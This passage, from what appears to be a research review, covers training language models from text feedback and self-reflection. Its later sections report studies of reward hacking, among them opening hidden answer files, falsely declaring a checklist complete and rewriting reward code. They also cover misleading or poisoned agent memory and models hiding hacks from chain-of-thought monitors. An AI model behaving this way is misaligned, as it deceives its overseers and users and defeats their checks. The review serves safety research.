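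Shi and colleagues kept training computation similar by giving GRPO ten attempts per task and ERL five first attempts and five second ones. ERL also had to write reflections, but it was still ahead when they compared the methods by training time.

The large gain on Sokoban partly reflects how badly GRPO did. GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from when all ten attempts at a task fail, which probably happened often. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached over 40% on Sokoban when Jiang and colleagues trained another 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, so its failure here is probably due in large part to the hidden rules or other details of the set-up. Shi and colleagues suggest that the gain on HotpotQA was smaller because the task has fewer unknown rules to work out and gives partial credit.

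The last column gives results without the written reflection. The model instead retried with its whole first attempt in the prompt and a general instruction to do better. Qwen3-4B still reached 0.59 on Sokoban, so about two thirds of its gain over GRPO didn't require a reflection. Nearly all of Olmo-3-7B's gain required one. On FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B did much worse without reflections than it did with ordinary GRPO. Both ablations kept the final training step, so they don't show how much that step contributes.

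Memory made little difference in most cases, and Olmo-3-7B did slightly better on Sokoban without it. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model that is poor at reflecting may store inaccurate lessons early in training and then keep using them.

### Scoring each token in hindsight

A second attempt takes about as long to write as the first. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid this cost by having the model reread its first attempt with the feedback in view. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), came out in January 2026. The model without the feedback is the student, and the same model with the feedback in its prompt is the "self-teacher". The self-teacher doesn't write anything. It only calculates how likely each token of the student's attempt would have been if the student had known the feedback. The advantage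 of a token is

advantage = log [ p(token | task, feedback, earlier tokens) / p(token | task, earlier tokens) ]

In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))` and receives feedback telling it not to include n. Suppose the "+" had a probability of 0.9 without the feedback and 0.09 with it. Its advantage would be log(0.09/0.9), or about −2.3. The word "list" is just as likely either way, so its advantage is 0. GRPO would give every token of this failed attempt the same negative advantage, including "list".

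SDPO also scores tokens that the model didn't write. If the probability of a closing bracket in place of the "+" rises from 0.05 to 0.80, the bracket gets an advantage of log 16, or about +2.8. The update therefore makes the bracket more likely, in addition to making the "+" less likely. Hübotter and colleagues calculate these scores for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, which takes much less time than generating new text.

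Like Reflexion, the scores depend on the assumption that a model can find the fault once it knows what went wrong. Zhang's definition of credit compares the actual results of different steps, but SDPO's advantage only measures how the model's predictions change. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their advantages are biased estimates of what would raise the expected reward, while GRPO's are unbiased but much less specific.

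### What SDPO gained

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, with failed tests and error messages as feedback. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Both methods seem to have trained on the problems used for scoring, with half of the tests available. Comparing the two methods is still fair, but the scores don't show how well either would do on new problems. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.5% without such practice, so its score shouldn't be compared with theirs.

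The error messages explain only part of the gain. If another attempt at the same problem succeeds, SDPO also shows it to the self-teacher. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the test output, 42.6% with only a successful attempt, and 48.3% with both. Also adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because it biased the self-teacher toward that attempt.

To separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of scoring each token, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's scores over each attempt, so that every token in an attempt got the same advantage. This version still beat GRPO, but scoring tokens individually worked better. They also tried generating new solutions with the feedback in the prompt and fine-tuning on the successful ones, much as in ERL's last step. This reached 42.7% and required twice as many attempts as SDPO.

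SDPO also works without written feedback, as long as some attempts at a question succeed. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a score, it averaged about 70%, compared with 67% for GRPO. Most of the lead came from chemistry, where Olmo-3-7B reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better version of GRPO. GRPO did better on biology with both models, and on tool use with Olmo.

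Weak models benefit less, as with Reflexion. SDPO only slightly outperformed GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 model and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates worked better for the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

### Changing the weights for one hard problem

SDPO can also learn from a problem that the model has never solved, which GRPO can't do with a pass-or-fail reward. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine LiveCodeBench problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. For each problem, SDPO repeatedly updated the model's weights using feedback from its failed attempts.

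Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent retries. A third method kept the model's weights fixed and added the feedback from each failure to the prompt, as Reflexion does with its notes. It found a solution 35.6% of the time. On 19 somewhat easier problems, the figures were about 78% for SDPO, 72.3% for independent retries and 68.4% for the third method.

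SDPO's 12-point lead over retries on the hardest problems amounts to about one problem in nine, and SDPO solved one that neither of the other methods could. It also reached a 22% chance of success with about a third as many attempts.

Even with one round of feedback, the self-teacher failed to solve 78% of these problems across both sets. Its judgments of individual tokens were still good enough to improve the model gradually. The method that added feedback to the prompt eventually ran out of room and had to discard the oldest feedback, which may be why it fell behind. It kept the raw feedback, so the result doesn't show how well a short list of carefully written lessons would have worked.

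### Critiques from a larger model

Feedback can come from another model instead of a program. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model with 235 billion weights criticize the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, which then tried again. The critiques were available only during training, so the aim was to improve Llama's first answer.

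They tested two ways to do this. In self-distillation, the model learns to give its second answer to the original question without seeing the critique. In feedback modeling, it learns to predict the critique. The table shows scores for first answers. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, and LitBench scores creative writing from 1 to 10.

| Method | Knights and Knaves | Shortest path | MATH500 | LitBench |
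|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8% | 3.4% | 37.6% | 4.20 |
| GRPO, one answer | 37.3% | 38.5% | 52.6% | 6.83 |
| GRPO, two answers with a critique | 35.2% | 38.4% | 52.3% | 6.41 |
| Feedback Descent (text only) | 5.5% | 3.5% | 41.5% | 8.25 |
| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 83.0% | 54.8% | 8.80 |
| Feedback modeling | 88.0% | 90.5% | 56.7% | 8.40 |

Training with GRPO on both answers usually improved the first one only about as much as training on single answers did, perhaps because the model could learn to rely on the critique. The one large exception was a puzzle called Binary Matrix, where 95.0% of first answers were right, compared with 12.5% after training on single answers. The gains from self-distillation and feedback modeling were large on puzzles and small on mathematics. Some of the benefit must come from the larger model's knowledge, which GRPO on single answers didn't use.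 But replacing the critiques with a statement of whether the answer was correct made self-distillation less effective, so the content of the critiques mattered.

Song and colleagues also tested the standard correction for training on answers written with help, a correction that STaR leaves out. It weights each answer by a ratio of probabilities multiplied over all the tokens, so the weight of a long answer can become extremely large or small. In their experiments, the correction made training unstable even when they limited the size of the weights, and giving every answer a weight of 1, as STaR does, worked better.

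The choice of baseline also mattered. Suppose 20% of first answers and all second answers are right. Subtracting the second answers' average score gives each second answer an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Their advantage is 0.8 if the first answers' average is subtracted instead. Using the first answers' average worked better than training only on correct second answers, as in ERL's last step, because failed second answers also affected the weights.

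### What the token scores reward

In May 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, examined what SDPO's token scores measure. If the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with each other, the scores for a whole response add up to

total = log [ p(feedback | task, response) / p(feedback | task) ]

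A token therefore gets a high score if it makes the feedback easier to predict, even if it is irrelevant to the problem. In one coding example, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored as high as the choice of algorithm.

Taken literally, the formula would even reward tokens that make an error message more likely. In practice, the self-teacher's prompt presents the message as feedback on an earlier failure and includes an instruction to write a correct solution, which should lead the model to give those tokens lower probability. This depends on the model interpreting the prompt correctly, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

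Shen and colleagues' fix, CREDIT, replaces the problem in the self-teacher's prompt with an unrelated one while keeping the same response and feedback. A token that is still likely after the swap is probably generic, so CREDIT subtracts a fraction of the token's log-probability under the swapped prompt from its score. This raised the average over five science and tool-use benchmarks from 66.0% to 67.0% with Qwen3-8B, and from 63.8% to 68.2% with Olmo-3-7B. It also raised Olmo's tool-use score from 61.5% to 67.4%, compared with 64.4% for GRPO. The tool-use test has only 68 prompts, so the order of the three methods there is uncertain. Subtracting too much made the results worse.

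The small gain with Qwen3-8B suggests that generic credit is a fairly minor problem for SDPO when the model is strong enough. GRPO averaged only 58.4% with the same model, so most of the benefits of token scores remain despite this problem.

### When self-distillation makes a model worse

Training can also collapse. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO eventually broke down when the self-teacher always used the student's latest weights. Accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 48.8% when the self-teacher's weights stayed fixed and 50.6% when they changed slowly. Shen and colleagues saw a sharper collapse when they showed the self-teacher the reasoning from an attempt but not the solution. Accuracy rose to 57.1% by step 35 and then fell to 26.7%.

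*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation in mathematics, describes the field's main problem as a gradual narrowing of the reasoning a model can produce. Other kinds of training can also cause this, but Robert and Qader argue that giving the teacher extra information makes it worse.

One reason is that a teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need to express doubt or try another approach. The student learns to write with the same confidence without having the solution. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that reasoning was lost mostly where the student was uncertain what to write next, and that the teacher often discouraged words expressing uncertainty at those points. Mixing the teacher's predictions with the original model's restored some of this reasoning and raised average accuracy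 by up to 4.1 points.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing expressions of uncertainty too much can substantially harm reasoning, even when the training examples are all correct. SDPO's short responses may therefore not be purely an advantage. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's and presented this as more efficient reasoning. In their chemistry example, the GRPO model wrote "wait" 25 times in 5,549 tokens and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Much of the GRPO model's hesitation was clearly useless, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to use similar language to check its work and change its approach, and a model may need those habits for harder problems.

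*Learning from the Self-future* (2026) applied self-distillation to diffusion language models, which refine a text over several passes instead of writing it one token at a time. Training sometimes collapsed after performance peaked, which also happens in ordinary reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

### Recovering in the middle of a task

In long tasks, an agent may need to recover from an error without starting over. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, first measured how often an agent makes errors and corrects them. Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 84% of its trials on two tool-use benchmarks and later corrected only 19% of its faulty steps, as judged by GPT-5.6 Terra.

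ReflectPO, published in October, looks for two signs of trouble: points where several trials with the same history take different actions and get different results, and loops where the agent returns to the same actions and observations. A stronger model writes a hint, and the agent continues from a saved state after the mistake. Training then removes the hint from the prompt so the agent learns to recover without it.

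The shared histories also help with credit assignment. Suppose eight trials begin identically and three succeed, for an average of 0.375. Three of the eight take action A next, and two of those succeed, so A's credit is 0.667 − 0.375 = +0.29. The other five take action B, and one succeeds, so B's credit is 0.2 − 0.375 = −0.175. This is close to Zhang's definition of credit because it compares alternatives from the same point. But trials soon diverge in a long task, and every action after the last shared point receives the credit assigned at that point.

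Credit for the actions after a hint is the difference between the new score and the original trial's score. Every action gets the same credit, even if only one of them fixed the problem.

ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 39.6% to 45.4%, while Reinforce++, the policy-gradient method it builds on, reached 41.3%. Nearly half of the 4-point gain over Reinforce++ came from the new way of assigning credit, without any reflection. The agent still rarely recovered from faulty steps, correcting them at a rate only 2.5 points higher than with Reinforce++. A stronger model wrote the hints, so the results also don't show that an agent could learn to recover by using its own reflections.

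In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both main ways of moving written lessons into the weights. They extracted recovery rules from pairs of failed and successful trials in simulated services, some with deliberate errors such as timeouts. They first trained the agent on successful recoveries with the rules removed from its prompt, as in ERL. The agent then practiced without the rules, and they scored its tokens by how their probabilities changed when the rules were added, as in SDPO. They kept a simulated user's corrections in the prompt because an agent would also see such corrections in real use.

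### When changing the text works better

*GEPA* (2025) improves the prompt, whereas all of the methods above update the model's weights. It runs an AI system on some tasks, has a language model diagnose problems in the trajectories, and writes new prompts to fix them. Because the diagnosis may be wrong, GEPA tests each new prompt. It keeps the prompts on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other prompt matches or beats on every measure, and combines their lessons. Unlike a Reflexion note, a GEPA prompt applies to many tasks.

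GEPA scored substantially higher than GRPO with far fewer trials. GRPO used 24,000, which is impractical for many developers when each trial is slow. If a trial takes ten minutes, 24,000 trials take 4,000 hours of running time, while a few hundred take a day or two. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, by over 10%.

However, GEPA differs from GRPO in two ways. It stores its lessons in text instead of weights, and it reads the trajectories, while GRPO learns only from their scores. SDPO reached GRPO's accuracy with a quarter of the attempts while changing the weights, so at least some of GEPA's advantage could come from reading more feedback rather than from storing lessons in text. A fair test would give both methods the same feedback.

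Song and colleagues' experiments come closer to this. Feedback Descent, the text-only method in their comparison, also used written feedback, but it left Llama-3.1-8B at about 5% on *Knights and Knaves*. Self-distillation and feedback modeling, which changed the weights, reached 80% or more. On LitBench, Feedback Descent scored 8.25, well above GRPO and not far below self-distillation's 8.80, but on a broader writing benchmark it did worse than the untrained model. Feedback Descent isn't GEPA, so these results don't establish how GEPA would have done.

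A plausible explanation is that a prompt can tell a model what to do but can't give it much new skill. A rule such as "show the ending through dialogue" may improve a story immediately, but telling a weak model to consider every case in a logic puzzle doesn't enable it to do so reliably. Written feedback is therefore a good first choice when trials are expensive and the model could already do the task with better instructions. It is also the only choice when developers can't change the model's weights. Training makes more sense when the task needs practice and there are enough trials to provide it.

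Developers can also use both. In *Towards Effective Experiential Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built up a bank of written lessons while training a model on mathematics. They supplied lessons with all of the problems in the first round of training, half in the second, and a quarter in the third. Between rounds, they rewrote the model's solutions to remove references to the lessons and fine-tuned the original model on a mixture of the rewritten and unedited solutions.

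Without lessons in its prompt, the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 32.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 30.1% for GRPO. With lessons, it reached 39.4%, so they still helped after training. But reaching the higher score also took several rounds of solving each problem and writing new lessons from the attempts, and some of the 7-point gain may come from those extra rounds.

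## What happens when the reward is wrong

STaR and Reflexion both repeat whatever scored well, so an error in the score affects later trials too. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces it to two overlapping causes, flawed scoring rules and gaps in the environment. For example, if a shop scores its service agent only by customer ratings, the agent may learn to refund everyone, and the shop needs a better scoring rule. When an agent solves puzzles by opening a file of answers, the scoring rule may be fine, and the designers need to remove the file.

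When the reward is wrong, a model can identify exactly what raised its score, and better credit assignment makes its behavior worse. This differs from lucky right answers and honest but false reflections, where the evaluator judges the outcome correctly but the model's reasoning is wrong.

### A stored lesson and a fine-tuned habit

STaR trains on a hack as soon as one earns a high score. Reflexion writes notes only after failures, so the problem arises when an honest attempt scores badly and the model writes itself advice on how to score better. In a mild version from programming, a wrong test leads the model to change a correct program. *COBALT* (2026) calls the general problem in-context reward hacking and finds considerable evidence of it even in recent models. Systems that also store successful trials can copy a hack directly from memory.

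A Reflexion note affects only later attempts at the same task, but within those attempts a hack tends to persist. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of earlier games. A hidden file contained the answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover the file, but a model that had opened it once almost always did so again. Two other models never opened it. Some persistence is unsurprising, since a model that has opened the file has its location in memory and has already shown that it will open it.

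A habit learned in fine-tuning can carry over to tasks that were not in the training data. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model on hacks that do minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking on serious-harm tasks from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that involved evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the habit may spread less in ordinary use. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models trained with reinforcement learning consistently learned to hack, but other kinds of misbehavior increased only on some tests.

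Finding a habit in the weights usually requires testing the model's behavior, because there are no notes to read. Tracing the habit to its cause is even harder. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

Deleting a bad record doesn't always remove the lesson, because the agent may already have built something else from it, such as a reusable skill. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted malicious records in agents that turn their experience into skills. After they deleted the records, 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still succeeded.

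When the reward is wrong, STaR has an advantage over methods that keep training the same weights. Each round starts from the original model, so a habit of exploiting the reward can pass to the next round only through the saved rationales. Developers who correct the evaluator can filter those rationales again and train a new model on the rest. This works only if the corrected evaluator detects the rationales that exploit the reward, and a model that already had the habit wrote some of them.

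### Reflection that finds the loophole

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) studied reward hacking when reflection is combined with expert iteration, the method behind STaR. The models it used are now old, but few other experiments test the two methods together.

The researchers adapted five tasks from an earlier study. In the mildest, the model gets a high score for agreeing with a user's philosophical views, and in the second, for praising weak poetry. In the next two, which are versions of the same task, the model must say whether a checklist for an expensive experiment is complete. The checklist is incomplete, but the model scores 1 for claiming it is complete and −1 otherwise. In the last task, the model can rewrite the code that calculates its own reward.

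In the first experiment, the model's weights stayed fixed. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its score, wrote a reflection and tried again, until an attempt reached the required score. The earlier attempts stayed in the prompt along with the reflections, whereas Reflexion would have kept only the reflections.

On the harder checklist task, GPT-4o-mini never falsely reported completion in 10,240 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of 512 series with reflection. GPT-4o gamed the task in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. With reflection, the rates for GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview rose as high as 97%, and the more capable models generally needed fewer rounds.

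Extra attempts don't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded in two percent of the 512 series, or about ten. If each series had at most ten attempts, as in a related experiment, there were at most 5,120 attempts in total, and twice that many single attempts had produced no successes. The models in these series also saw their scores and earlier attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues don't report a version with the scores but no reflections, so the separate effect of writing a reflection is unknown.

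Reflexion's self-reflection worked as intended. The model changed the step that caused the low score, but that step was the honest report, and the evaluator was wrong to penalize it.

The second experiment changed the weights of GPT-4o-mini. For each of the first four tasks, the researchers collected attempts that reached the required score, fine-tuned the model on them, and moved on to the next task. In one condition, the model generated the training data with single attempts. In the other, it had up to five attempts with reflection, and only the successful attempt went into the training data. Both conditions had the same budget of output tokens. The researchers then tested the resulting models with 1,024 single attempts per task, without reflection.

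In two of the three runs with reflection, the trained model rewrote its reward code, though very rarely. It never did so in the three runs with single attempts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had also never done so when they used reflection without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the examples found through reflection seems to have produced a habit that extended to a task outside the training data.

The difference between two runs and none is weaker evidence than it appears, because some runs ended early. The researchers stopped a run if a task yielded fewer than ten training examples. This ended two single-attempt runs and one run with reflection after the second task, so only one single-attempt run trained on all four tasks, compared with two runs with reflection. That single-attempt run had 342 examples from the harder checklist task, more than either complete reflection run, and still produced no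 tampering. A lack of examples from that task therefore can't fully explain the difference, but three runs per method on one model are too few to establish the cause.

The model could also score well on these tasks only by hacking, so every example in the training data was a hack. In ordinary training, hacks would probably be a small fraction of the successes. McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that the earlier study got similar results with a reward that also favored helpful, honest and harmless answers. They caution against drawing conclusions about large-scale training from experiments this small. Some of the hacks were not deliberate, since the model was trying to finish the missing checklist items even though it had been told that it was too late.

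### Memory that follows the ratings

The models in that study could not succeed at their tasks honestly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful changes, which they call misevolution, in agents that learn from more ordinary experience.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software problems for three rounds and summarized its experience as strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had rewarded it for accepting such requests. The strategies for completing software tasks probably also made it more willing to complete harmful ones.

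Another experiment tested for reward hacking in a stricter sense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. For example, the history might show that refunds earned high ratings, while the new customer had not asked for one. On average, seven leading models chose the action that had scored well in the past in 71.8% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. They never chose it when the history was removed. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

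The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the experiment shows how models respond to a misleading record but not how often agents build one. They therefore also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

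Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Two 7-billion-weight Qwen models trained for 200 steps on coding tasks they set for themselves, and their safety scores drifted downward throughout. Shao and colleagues note that this kind of decline can happen even when the training data contains nothing harmful to copy. Deleting one record might have undone the sudden change in the refund case, but the gradual decline had no single cause to remove.

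### Newer models and attempted fixes

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) tested 11 newer models on 40 cases of the same kind. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses. The first three columns of figures are unweighted averages, calculated from the 11 models' individual scores.

| Scenario | No memory | Misleading memory | Misleading memory and a safety reminder | GPT-5.2, misleading memory | Claude Sonnet 4.5, misleading memory |
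|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Service | 1 | 89 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 | 50 | 0 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any scenario, so models don't have to follow a misleading memory. Most of the other models followed it nearly every time in customer service. The sales figures are harder to interpret because the models were already unsafe in about half of those cases without any memory. Each model's score in a scenario is probably based on only ten cases.

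A reminder in the prompt was an unreliable fix. It cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in sales from 100% to 0% but made no difference in service. For two other models, it raised the rate in sales from 80% to 100%. Shao and colleagues had somewhat better results when they told models to treat memories as references, not rules, which lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models over three rounds of related requests. They mixed misleading records into each model's memory, and a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticized cautious answers. With this feedback, the average unsafe rate rose to 87.8% in the third round, compared with 80.1% without it. The paper's text gives a first-round average of 71.6% with feedback, but the individual scores average about 75%, so the increase was smaller than the text suggests.

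Memory also explains only part of these rates. On questions about topics such as health and finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe in 27.3% of first-round cases without memory and 67.0% with it. But on tasks that used software tools, the two models that were tested without memory did about as badly as they did with it, so those failures must have come mainly from something else.

The most effective fix in this study was a tool that let the model correct its stored records. In the third round of questions with biased feedback, the average unsafe rate was 86% with no protection, 70% with safety instructions and 50% with the tool. Models with the tool could also search the web, so some of the improvement may come from looking up the right answer. On the software tasks, the tool lowered the third-round unsafe rate only from 90% to 82%.

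In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened during training under two methods, R-Zero and AZR, in which models set themselves tasks and train on the results. A separate model reviewed the tasks, reasoning, answers and test results, and a summary of its comments went into the prompts for later training steps. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model resisted a misleading memory on a version of the benchmark by Shao and colleagues.

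| Model | Before self-training | After self-training | With fixed safety instructions | With the outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, 8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |
| AZR, 7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| AZR Coder, 3B | 53.7 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| AZR Coder, 7B | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| AZR Coder, 14B | 73.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |

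Self-training lowered resistance in five of the six models, so a change to the weights can make a model more likely to follow a bad lesson in its memory. The reviewer restored some or all of that resistance in those five but had no effect on the smallest model.

The most recent models may need less protection. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

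### Can people see what the agent has learned?

Shinn and colleagues suggested that people could monitor an agent's reflections to check its intentions before it acts. The experiments on reward hacking give this some support. In some of the series that McKee-Reid and colleagues ran, the reflection contained an explicit plan to deceive the user, which a monitor could have caught before the next attempt. Shao and colleagues also used written logs to trace their service agent's collapse back to a single refund.

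The reasoning a model writes during a trial can also reveal reward hacking. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to check for reward hacking by a more advanced model in coding environments. GPT-4o detected it much better when it was given the model's reasoning than when it was given only the actions and outputs.

But a harmful lesson can look harmless. An agent may accurately record that a refund earned a high rating, with no intention to cheat, and a reader would have to know the shop's refund policy to see the problem. Checking the agent's actions against that policy would catch the problem, even though monitoring its reflections for bad intentions would not.

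Monitoring also depends on training that doesn't teach the model to hide what it is doing. In October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the report's account of a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

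During training, the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement while the model was hacking more.

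Google also examined a comparable run in which the reward did not depend on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is the best available evidence on methods that reward only outcomes, such as STaR and the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and it is fairly reassuring. If a rationale openly describes a hack and the hack scores well, STaR trains the model on both, so the model becomes more likely to hack but also more likely to write that it is hacking.

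However, an outcome reward doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. In the reproduction with open models, adding a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behavior, produced models that hacked while writing as if they were solving the problem. GRPO normally includes this kind of penalty. A plausible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about hacking, so the penalty discouraged such text even though the reward didn't depend on it.

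Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning when they filter training data. In the cybersecurity study described earlier, the researchers rejected rationales that openly relied on the correct label in the prompt. That filter keeps a rationale that used the label without mentioning it. Any rule that discards reasoning because it mentions a shortcut carries the same risk, even if the main reward depends only on the answer.

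Reflexion avoids this pressure because it never trains the model on its reflections. Retroformer and LaMer do train on them, but they score a reflection by the result of the next trial, so a reflection that openly states a plan for a successful hack gets the same reward as one that hides it. Adding a penalty for reflections that mention cheating would be dangerous because it would put direct pressure on the written text, as in Google's run. A monitor can still read the reflections and alert a person, as long as its verdict doesn't become part of the reward.

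Some hacks can be detected without reading the agent's reasoning. The Wordle environment built by Roth and colleagues, for example, records whether the agent opens the answer file. This works only for loopholes the designers already know about, and Roth and colleagues had planted this one themselves.
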